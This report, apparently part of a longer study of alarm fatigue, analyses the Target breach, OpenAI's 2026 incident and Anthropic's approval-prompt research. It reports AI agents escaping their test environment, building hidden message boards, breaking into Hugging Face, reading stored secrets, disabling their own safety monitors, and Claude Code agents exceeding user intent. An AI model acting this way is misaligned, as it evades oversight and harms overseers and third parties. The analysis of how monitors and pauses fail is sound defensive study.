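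Activations went up in New Jersey and escalations went down in the other study, but both results could count as success. In New Jersey, calling the team was the response to the alert, while on the four units an early response was meant to prevent such calls, among other things. The method also describes only patients near the threshold, and there may have been too few deaths among them to show a difference.

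Sending alerts straight to a team could make ward staff less likely to call for help themselves. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* found that automatic alerts partly replaced calls from ward doctors. That is harmless if the software reached the team before the doctors would have called. But if doctors and nurses start leaving the calls to the software, as people in the Berlin experiments left checks to a partner, patients whose scores stay low will be at greater risk, because the team gets no alert about them even though a nurse may see that they look unwell.

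## Security teams: the Target breach of 2013

Late in 2013, criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the US retailer Target, along with contact details for up to 70 million customers. At least 12 million people were in both groups, so the theft affected at most about 98 million. Target's security software had detected some of the intruders' activity. According to press reports, the team that first saw the alerts passed them to a second team, which did nothing.

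### What the software flagged

The best-known account is *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article by Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014). They spoke to more than ten former Target employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the breach. The Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, described the quoted sources as mostly unnamed.

By this account, Target had specialists in Bangalore, India, who monitored its computers around the clock and were to notify the security operations centre (SOC) in Minneapolis of anything suspicious. By Saturday 30 November, the attackers had already put malware on Target's tills to copy card numbers. That day they installed a second program to send the numbers out of the network, and a detection tool from the security firm FireEye flagged it. The specialists in Bangalore received the alert and told the SOC,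 which did not react.

The Senate Commerce Committee majority staff's report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) adds details from security firms. The attackers installed three versions of the second program on 30 November and updated it twice around midnight between 2 and 3 December. FireEye's tool raised an urgent alert at each installation. Symantec's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. But the staff took the details about both products from Businessweek, so their report doesn't independently confirm them.

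Target's chief financial officer confirmed part of the story to the committee under his own name in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (Mulligan, 2014). The table lists the source for each step.

| Date in 2013 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter the network | Mulligan, who says this "appears" to be the date |
| About 28 November | Antivirus software flags a server | Riley and colleagues |
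| 30 November to 3 December | FireEye's tool flags the program that sends data out | Riley and colleagues |
| 30 November | Bangalore notifies Minneapolis | Riley and colleagues |
| No date given | Target's analysts evaluate some of the intruders' activity | Mulligan |
| 2 December | Card data starts to leave the network | Seculert, a security firm |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department warns Target | Mulligan |
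| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes the malware from nearly all its US tills | Mulligan |

According to the Businessweek article quoted in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014), the alerts came before any card data had left Target's network. That fits the alerts of 30 November, but the later ones probably came some hours after the first transfer, because the program sent data only between 10 am and 6 pm and the updates came around midnight. Responding to them could still have prevented most of the theft, which went on for about two weeks.

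### Why the analysts might have let it go

Target said that its analysts had evaluated some of the intruders' activity, and that it was now asking whether different judgements would have led to a different outcome. The Associated Press' *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014) reported a spokeswoman's statement that the company logs a vast number of technical events each week. According to Mulligan, Target's systems logged more than a billion events a day, and software narrowed these to a few hundred for the SOC. Analysts reviewed those and opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment.

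If that is right, somebody noticed at least some of the signs, and habituation in the strict sense is a poor explanation. But "evaluated" could mean an hour's work or a two-second glance. A company facing lawsuits also has reasons to describe a failure as a judgement that turned out badly.

Overload is possible but less certain than it was at Milford Haven. If "a few hundred" means 300 alerts a day, one arrived about every five minutes. If each took ten minutes to check, the full set would take 50 hours of work a day, or about six people on eight-hour shifts. Mulligan did not say how many analysts shared the work.

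Target's analysts may also have doubted the alert. FireEye gave it the generic name "malware.binary", and an analyst could learn very little from that about what the program did. The committee's staff suggested that the analysts might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often, but the staff had no figures on how often the tool had been wrong.

The alerts were stronger evidence together than separately. Suppose only 1% of the FireEye alerts were true, and in a given week the antivirus software flagged half of all infected servers and 1% of clean ones. If both products flagged the same server independently, the chance of a real infection would rise from 1% to about 34%. The chance would be lower if the same harmless program could set off both products. Still, an analyst who looked up the server's recent history would have had much more reason to investigate than one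 who judged each alert alone.

The potential loss could have justified checking even a very doubtful alert. Target put its costs for the last quarter of 2013 at $61 million, and Senator Claire McCaskill cited an estimate of about $200 million for banks and credit unions, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). If a thorough investigation cost $1,000, a 1 in 61,000 chance of preventing Target's own loss would have made it worthwhile for the company. Counting the losses of banks and credit unions as well, a 1 in 261,000 chance would have been enough. But the analysts could not know that so much was at stake, and most malware does far less damage.

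### Why automatic deletion was off

According to the committee's staff, who again relied partly on Businessweek, FireEye's tool could delete malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. Most SOCs also avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business, because their detection tools raise so many false alarms, according to *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022).

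Deleting the wrong file could stop a server that the shops needed, and 30 November was the Saturday after Thanksgiving, when American shops are very busy. Switching off automatic deletion can therefore be sensible, but malware then stays in place until a person acts, so the company needs to be confident that somebody will.

Target could have chosen something in between. For example, the tool might have blocked a suspicious server's internet connection for an hour. Staff could easily have reversed the block, and it would have delayed the theft. Target's engineers would have had to judge whether the shops could run normally without that connection.

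### Handing over an alert

According to Businessweek, the security team in Bangalore was responsible for notifying the team in Minneapolis, and its part was complete once it had done so. But a notification alone does not require any particular person to make a decision by a particular time.

Both teams can then believe that the alert is being handled. The senders can believe this because they have told people with more authority. The receivers may assume that the senders would phone if it were serious, or that a colleague on the same shift is dealing with it. This would be diffusion of responsibility across two teams, though it is a guess that anyone at Target reasoned this way.

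Splitting the response between two teams can also reduce the number of attacks caught, though a company might mistake it for a double check. If the first team can only pass the alert on, both teams have to get it right, as both people do under the EU's two-person rule. If each team independently catches 90% of attacks, together they catch 81%, whereas one such team with the authority to act would catch 90%.

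Many security teams work under this restriction. Five of the seven SOCs in Alahmadi and colleagues' study monitored other organisations' networks for a fee. A lead analyst at one of them said his team monitors and notifies customers but has no authority to shut down communications. An engineer at another said most analysts are afraid not to report an alarm, so they send customers quite a lot of them "to be on the safe side".

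That caution protects the sender but makes the receiver's job harder. Suppose the first team gets 300 alerts a day, three of them true. If it dismisses 90% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones, it passes on about 33 alerts, of which 9% are true. If it is more cautious and dismisses only 20% of the false alerts, it passes on about 240, of which little more than 1% are true. The second team then has almost as many alerts to sort through as the first did, and learns that a warning from the first team means very little.

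Distance may make a handover worse. At one in-house SOC in the study, an analyst who was unsure could ask the manager sitting three feet away. He got an answer at once and knew that the manager had heard him. Bangalore and Minneapolis are on opposite sides of the world, eleven and a half hours apart in winter.

Under a safer rule, the sender would stay responsible for the alert until a named person in the other team accepts it and records a decision with a reason. The decision is needed because accepting an alert only acknowledges it. If nobody replies within a set time, such as an hour, the sender would call the next person on a list. This takes both teams time, so it works only if the first team passes on few enough alerts.

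Responsibility at Target was also divided higher up. Mulligan told the senators that several teams worked on data security and reported to several executives. The committee's chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said this worried him. Edith Ramirez, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said a company needs at least one person in charge of its data security programme. Having one executive in charge would make it easier to agree on a rule for handovers, but that executive would still have to name who answers an alert on a Saturday.

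### What Target changed

The improvements Mulligan listed were mainly technical barriers. Target separated parts of its network more strictly and required a second proof of identity from more users at login. It sped up installing software that lets tills run only approved programs. It also brought forward a $100 million move to payment cards with chips, whose data is much harder to reuse for fraud.

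These measures can work without anyone answering an alert. Mulligan said little about the security team itself, only that the company was taking "a hard look" at its organisation. He was speaking about three months after the theft, too early to tell whether any of this had helped.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues studied what analysts mean when they complain of false positives. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, most of them in Britain, whom they reached through senior managers. The sample was small and not random, so it is better evidence of how analysts think than of how common their problems are.

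In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often gave false positives, and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools often missed attacks, and six disagreed. Opinion may have been split because misses are harder to notice than false alarms. One participant reported that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another reported 50 in 200.

The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate for his own SOC. The researchers concluded that most of those alarms were "benign triggers", meaning that legitimate activity set them off. For example, an alarm may correctly flag an out-of-date version of Java, a common software platform. Old versions can be a real weakness, but many companies keep them because older systems depend on them.

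Another example is closer to an ordinary false alarm. One customer sold drop tables, and "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database. Each sale set off an alert from a rule meant to catch attacks on databases. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because it might one day detect a real attack.

A better rule would distinguish a furniture order from a database command, but better detection would not remove the Java alerts, because they are already accurate. To stop those, the company has to update the software or accept the risk and record an exception.

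Analysts also need to know what their colleagues are doing. One analyst described investigating a flood of unusual network traffic that even the networking team, which sat next to his own, could not explain. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the analysts. A log of planned changes could have saved them the investigation.

Exceptions are risky because attackers can imitate whatever a company ignores. Target's intruders disguised the program that sent out the stolen card data as a product of BMC Software, which makes tools for managing computer systems. An analyst who had seen many harmless alerts about such tools would have had good reason to dismiss another.

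Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking so many alarms can desensitise analysts, but interviews can't measure that. Analysts may complain about harmless alerts and still recognise the dangerous ones, as the air-traffic controllers seemed to. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often analysts miss real attacks when they receive many harmless alerts and when they receive few.

### When AI sorts the alerts first

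Target's analysts already depended on software to sort their work. If it reduced a billion events a day to about 300, they saw about one in every three million and relied on the software to be right about the rest. AI can go further by reading each alert and either closing it or suggesting a verdict before an analyst sees it.

Such a sorter could reduce missed attacks while also making analysts too trusting. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive each day, ten of them real attacks, and analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they examine. The sorter passes on 200 alerts, which include nine of the ten attacks, and closes the rest. In the last row of the table, analysts rely on the sorter's suggested verdicts and recognise only 70% of the attacks they examine.

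| Attacks found each day, out of ten | Team with time for 200 alerts | Team with time for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No sorter | 1.8 | 9 |
| Sorter, with analysts as careful as before | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Sorter, with analysts who trust its verdicts | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The sorter helps the overloaded team a great deal, even if its analysts become less careful. The other team does worse in both cases, because it used to examine the alerts that the sorter now closes. So the benefit depends heavily on how many alerts went unread before. The calculation also assumes that the attacks stay the same. An attacker who learns which alerts the sorter closes can use the same trick repeatedly, whereas analysts may differ in what they miss.

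Software that sorts alerts may also learn from analysts' past decisions, including the bad ones. Until 12 December, Target's records may have shown the FireEye alerts as reviewed and harmless, and software trained on those records would have learned to close similar alerts. If analysts could explain why they had closed an alert, someone could check the reason before the software copied the decision. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) examines whether analysts can give such explanations.

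To test whether a sorter makes it safer, a company could run simulated attacks and count how many led to a response, with and without the sorter. A fall in the number of alerts is not enough evidence, since a sorter that closed every alert would produce the largest fall. The company could also have analysts examine a random 5% of the alerts that the sorter closes. In the example above, they would examine 40 extra alerts a day and find a missed attack about once every three weeks. This is too slow to stop most attacks, but the team would gradually learn which kinds the sorter misses.

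## OpenAI's alerts about its own agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not asked them to attack anyone. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, even though some of its staff had seen warning signs since late May.

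OpenAI's staff were dealing with their own company's tests and could stop them, whereas Target's analysts had to work out what an outsider's program was doing on a network the shops depended on.

### Four signals

OpenAI described the warning signs in a technical report in August, while it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early ones. The company had an interest in presenting the staff's decisions favourably. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behaviour separately, but nearly everything public about what the staff knew comes from OpenAI.

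OpenAI meant many of the agents to work separately and without internet access during training. In May, some started leaving notes for one another on a server that was only supposed to supply them with software. The notes grew into an improvised message board, and some agents also found ways to reach the internet. By late June, agents were doing similar things in ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran this test with some safeguards off to measure the agents' full ability.

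| Date | Signal | What followed | Timing relative to the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say | 46 days before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network | Staff investigated and advised that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the software server crashed | Staff rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July | 6 days before |
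| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | 8 days after it began |

Besides habituation and diffusion of responsibility, two other explanations need testing. Staff may have known what was happening but expected little harm from it. Or someone may have known something important but had no agreed way to tell the people who made the decisions.

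### What staff knew in May and June

Habituation in the strict sense is a poor explanation for the first two signals, because people noticed both of them.

OpenAI has not said which team saw the message board in May, what the team thought of it or whether it told anyone. The team may have found the behaviour unremarkable. Agents often engage in reward hacking, raising their scores in ways their developers did not intend, and researchers are used to finding and correcting it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a case from April in which OpenAI told a group of agents to use only local files. When the agents had trouble sharing files, one uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link.

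If the team knew of similar cases and none had done much damage, it would have expected little harm from another, like the engineers in the earlier example who had seen only $500 problems. News of a serious break-in might have changed that expectation.

More is public about the 27 June alert. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. So they noticed the alert, believed it and understood much of its cause. They failed when deciding what to do, and the explanation that fits best is that they misjudged how serious the problem was.

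Their judgement is easier to defend than it now looks. ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, so a network scan is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. Suppose 1% of agents are trying to escape the test environment, and 80% of those scan the network, compared with 20% of the rest. A scan then raises the chance that an agent is trying to escape from 1% to only about 4%.

The message board was much better evidence, because nothing in the test called for one. If half of the agents trying to get out use such a board, compared with 1% of the others, and board use is independent of the scanning, then finding the board raises the chance that an agent was trying to get out from 4% to about 67%. These figures are invented, but they show why the responders should have given more weight to the board they found than to the alert that led them to it.

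The responders also seem to have missed the most serious part of the incident. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, but OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July. Pausing the test would have given staff time to investigate further before deciding how serious the problem was.

It is not entirely clear who decided not to stop the test. OpenAI wrote that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they "determined" it. If they were only advising, somebody else was free to stop the test. The on-call staff could have thought they were giving an opinion, while the people running the test took it as permission to continue. That would be diffusion of responsibility, but it is only a hypothesis, and OpenAI has not reported that anyone assumed somebody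 else would act.

In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. In a summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should" have. OpenAI also acknowledged in the summary that weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and escalated them contributed to the incident.

### A repaired server

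Within a day or so of the 5 July alert, staff had taken the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's maker about the flaw. People who had stopped noticing or believing alerts would not have responded this way.

The people responding treated the problem as a security hole in a server. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again and built a new message board. The model behind most of this activity had been in training while the first board existed, so closing one route did not change its tendency to look for another.

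Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, so the best explanation for this part of the incident is that they lacked a channel for reporting it to leaders. Either nobody told OpenAI's leaders about the board, or somebody mentioned it in a way they did not take in. At Target, by contrast, the first team passed the alert on.

If nobody told the leaders, they needed a record that linked the new incident to the old one, but if somebody did, they needed a colleague who understood agents well enough to explain why the notes mattered. OpenAI has promised to specify which teams must help respond to such incidents, which should help with the second problem and possibly the first.

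Diffusion of responsibility could also have been involved. The team that saw the board in May and the responders who found it in June might each have assumed that the leaders already knew. Asking them would settle little, as with the students in the 1968 experiments. Messages and incident tickets from those weeks would be better evidence, since they would show whether anybody tried to pass the information on.

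A warning from outside did not reveal the problem either. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Agents had been asking one another for material from Hugging Face on the new message board since 8 July, so anyone reading the board would have had reason to ask whether the agents were involved in the break-in.

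The alert that finally exposed the agents came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, or 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents took control of more of OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. OpenAI does not say when someone first looked at the alert, so the delay may have happened because staff were asleep, investigated slowly or hesitated.

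OpenAI then took much longer to stop the work than to decide to stop it. It believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models by 23 July, but found another copy running on 29 July. It is now building tools to find and halt tests by type, which would also make it easier to act on the next alert.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI's new procedure relies on software that monitors an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The software looks for signs of misbehavior such as deception, cheating or sabotage. It was not monitoring the tests that led to the break-in.

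When the monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as one for crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the activity unless somebody shows that it can safely continue. On 27 June, the default was the opposite, and the test went on because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

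| What staff establish | As on 27 June | New rule | With the planned automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert is false | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| The alert is true | Continue unless staff judge that it must stop | Pause | Pause |
| They cannot tell in 30 minutes | Continue | Pause | Pause |
| Nobody answers | Continue | Continue | Stop |

The rule makes the most difference when staff cannot tell whether an alert is true. Suppose that 10 of 100 severe alerts are true. In half an hour, staff clear 70 of the 90 false ones and confirm six of the true ones, leaving 24 unclear, four of them true. The old default would let all 24 activities continue, including the four dangerous ones. The new rule pauses all 24, 20 of them needlessly. This is worthwhile if pausing a dangerous activity prevents, on average, more than six times the harm that a pause causes.

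The rule also means that the person who wants a training run to continue has to justify that decision. Without it, someone who halts an expensive run on a suspicion may have to defend that choice to colleagues, and will look foolish if nothing was wrong.

OpenAI describes safety, security and research teams receiving a page and pausing the activity, but it does not name one person to make that decision. In the volunteer's dilemma, when a player who acts loses a tenth of what is at stake, all three players in a group hold back about 3% of the time. OpenAI says it will clarify who has the right to pause or end an activity, which could solve this problem.

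OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people paged do not respond within a short time. In the longer term, it aims to shut down severe cases without any human action. An automatic stop would help if three teams all waited for one another and none answered the page. But if one person acknowledged the page and then waited for a colleague, the system might count that as a response.

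A fast agent can do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, agents first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC, and by 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had posted working credentials on their message board. A team that followed the half-hour rule perfectly could have paused them just after that. An alert about the preparations, which took days, would have been much more useful.

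OpenAI says that its current monitor would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it is a weak test, because the company used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. Staff also already had an alert two weeks before the break-in, so an extra page would have helped only if they had responded to it differently.

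Whether the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June depends on what counts as a false positive. The responders confirmed that the activity was real, so a strict reading would have required a pause. But the security analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues studied also used "false positive" for accurate alerts about harmless activity. Staff who believed the agents were only doing the hacking that the test called for could have called the alert false in that sense and let the test continue. The rule would also have applied only if the monitor had rated the alert as severe, and a scan of the network might not have qualified.

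Staff could also start marking alerts as false positives as automatically as British train drivers cancel the warning horn in their cabs. A needless pause visibly wastes computing time, while wrongly clearing an alert usually has no visible consequence. OpenAI could require staff to write a reason for each alert they clear, and have someone else check a sample of the reasons.

Staff could make better use of the half-hour if alerts gave them better information. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If an alert showed that the agent was stuck on an unsolved task, staff would know at once to be more suspicious of the agent. OpenAI worked this out only afterwards, but it could include this information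 in future alerts.

### An alert acknowledged in three minutes

A real incident tested the new procedure on 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI described it. During a training run, a model had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet, but it got around the restriction and asked an outside chatbot questions.

*Durum ciddi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, gives most of the times in the table. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, which agrees with the last row.

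| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent gets a reply from outside | |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises an alert at the highest severity | 12 |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges it | 3 |
| 12:34 | The run stops | 149 |

Detection and acknowledgement together took 15 minutes, and 91% of the total delay came after somebody acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff should have paused the run by 10:32, two hours before they did.

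The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not. According to Business Standard, this led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026), from a Hungarian news site, describes uncertainty about whether somebody had to stop the run by hand. None of the three accounts explains why the automatic stop failed or what the reviewer did during those two and a half hours.

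The reviewer responded within three minutes, so habituation can't account for the delay. The case also differed from that of 5 July, when the important information failed to reach the people in charge. This alert had the highest rating, which is the only one that pages OpenAI's security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

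The staff may have relied on the automatic stop even after it failed. If they expected the system to end any truly dangerous run, they could have assumed that a run still going was acceptable. This would be automation bias, and also diffusion of responsibility, with staff relying on software to act instead of on other people.

Another possibility is that the activity looked trivial. The agent's first successful question was a test, and the reply was that the capital of France is Paris. Someone who saw only that exchange might have doubted that there was an emergency. The agent then sent 18 more questions, and four of them were about other ways to reach the web. OpenAI later described the incident as "a lot less severe" than some of its earlier ones, so the delay seems to have done little damage. The same delay in July would have given agents enough time to break into another company and share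 its credentials.

An automatic stop can be worth having even if people rely on it too much. Suppose that without one, staff fail to stop 10% of dangerous runs in time. With one, they become complacent and fail to stop 60% of the dangerous runs that it misses. If the automatic stop misses 5% of dangerous runs, only 3% continue. It would make things worse only if it missed more than one in six.

The confusion should be fairly easy to remove. The alert could state whether the automatic stop worked, and the rule could require whoever acknowledges the alert to stop the run if it didn't. Origo reports that OpenAI has promised to improve the process.

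OpenAI could check the improvement with unannounced drills, measuring the time until the run stops rather than the time until someone acknowledges the alert. If staff stopped the run in time in 20 out of 20 drills, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%, OpenAI would need 59 drills without a failure.

Some of the drills should take place at weekends, when an alert may well reach fewer people, or people who know less about the test. The four alerts fell on Saturday 27 June and on three Sundays, 5 July (the day after Independence Day), 19 July and 20 September. If alerts were equally likely on every day of the week, the chance of all four falling at a weekend would be about 0.7%. This could still be a coincidence, since people who look for patterns in dates usually find one. It may also still have been Friday in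 California when the 27 June alert came, and these accounts would have left out weekday alerts that staff handled well.

After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it could confirm that it had closed the gap in the network and had tested its defences further. It also added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the agent. These are strong measures against another escape by the same route, but they don't address the two-and-a-half-hour delay, which came from the response.

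### Signals that never become alerts

DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI's later review found similar earlier attempts to get onto the network, some of which its security systems had not properly detected. Rules for responding to alerts cannot help when no alert is raised.

A company can partly measure such misses by comparing its monitor's alerts with the incidents that employees report on their own. If employees report 20 incidents and the monitor had already flagged 17 of them, the monitor catches about 85% of the incidents that people notice. It may catch a much smaller share of the incidents that people don't notice. Employees tend to notice things that disrupt their work, such as a crashed server, but an agent that reaches the internet may not disrupt anyone's work.

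People outside the company may also see signs. Origo reports that a security researcher, Rowan Howard-Jones, found that agents linked to OpenAI had probed the statistics system of a United Nations trade body more than 16,000 times between 13 April and 19 June, or roughly 240 times a day. The internal team made its observation during this period, in late May. The agents appear to have wanted economic data that was already public, so each attempt may have looked harmless. The total was a much stronger signal, but noticing it required counting the attempts.

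In September, OpenAI gave its researchers a formal internal process for reporting safety issues, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. According to The Indian Express, researchers report misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what people intended) to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI's announcement, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, also covers how the company will disclose such cases to the public.

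The team that saw the message board in May would now know where to report it. The team would still have to decide that it was worth reporting, and may have misjudged that in May. OpenAI's August plan would partly solve this with a list of behaviours that require escalation at set levels of severity. The list is to include unauthorised coordination between agents, so a message board would qualify even if the person who found it thought it was harmless.

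In October, agents doing ordinary engineering work at OpenAI switched off alerts to the security team in one case and removed a monitor in another, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. Help Net Security reports that neither case received the top severity rating. OpenAI has since updated the software that reviews its coding agents' actions so that it blocks such changes, and plans to end any work that lacks adequate monitoring.

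People on call can't tell a monitor whose alerts reach nobody from one that has detected no problems. A test alert sent at the same time each day would let them tell, as long as one named person has to confirm that it arrived and investigate when it doesn't.

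## Approval prompts in AI agents

In an approval prompt, an AI agent asks a person for permission before taking an action. OpenAI's staff got their alerts after the agents had acted, but an agent that asks for approval doesn't act until someone approves. The main danger is that the person approves the action without checking it.

### What the user sees

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes, tests and runs software on a user's computer. It originally read files freely by default but asked before changing anything or running most commands (Anthropic, *Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). A few harmless commands, such as one that displays a file, needed no approval.

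The prompt is a one-line summary of the proposed action, according to Engineering Playbook's *Permission Modes*, an unofficial guide. The user can approve the action once, or approve it and turn off future prompts for that command.

When a user gives an agent a goal, the agent chooses the steps, and there can be many of them. To fix a bug, for example, an agent might edit four files, run the tests, correct two of the files, run the tests again, install a missing package and run the tests a third time. If every file change and command needs approval, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes, the user sees ten prompts, and a large task can easily produce dozens.

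Most of the actions are harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some exceptions from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. All three were trying to do what the user had asked but went further than the user wanted.

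### What a 97% approval rate shows

In that post, Anthropic wrote that users accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. The two figures may cover different users, so the difference doesn't show that people became less careful.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone can't show it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for actions the user should refuse. A careful user who refuses those ten and another 20 that are safe but unhelpful approves 97% of the prompts. A careless user who refuses 30 at random has the same approval rate but stops, on average, only 0.3 of the ten.

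The catch rate for approval prompts is the share of actions people should refuse that they do refuse. Researchers can measure it by planting such actions, much as airports test screeners with fake threats.

Users don't approve everything Claude Code proposes. They reject 39% of the plans it presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. But someone who rejects a plan may simply want a different design, so this gap doesn't measure how much attention users pay to danger.

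The changes people make to their settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Turning them off can be sensible, for example when the agent is working on a disposable copy of the code.

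Some standing permissions are much broader than they look. For example, an agent with permission to run any Python program can use one to delete files or send them to a stranger.

### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command in an approval prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

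The testers refused the commands 13.6% of the time, while an AI model that reviews each action before it runs blocked 89% of them. The full breakdown can be calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting a real database might do better. But even if they were four times as likely to refuse, they would still miss 46% of such commands.

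Testers refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would have been the fastest clickers, who were probably the least careful to begin with.

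Repetition within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "yes", failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage.

### How experienced users supervise

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the study's text as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

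Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This makes sense, because someone who has switched off the prompts can't object by refusing one.

The figures don't show whether experienced users catch more dangerous actions. They may interrupt because they dislike the agent's approach, and people who stay for hundreds of sessions may have differed from other users at the start. An interruption can also come too late, since deleting a database may take only a second.

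Anthropic found that its employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so people can intervene less while monitoring it just as closely.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each prompt makes people a little less careful with the next, a system that asks more often could be less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this:

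1. Software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and a person reviews the rest.
2. A dangerous action with a low score goes ahead without anyone seeing it.
3. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a limit, C, which is the reviewer's capacity.
4. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

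After n reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is certain to catch a dangerous action at the 25th review, but the chance falls to 60% at the 45th and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

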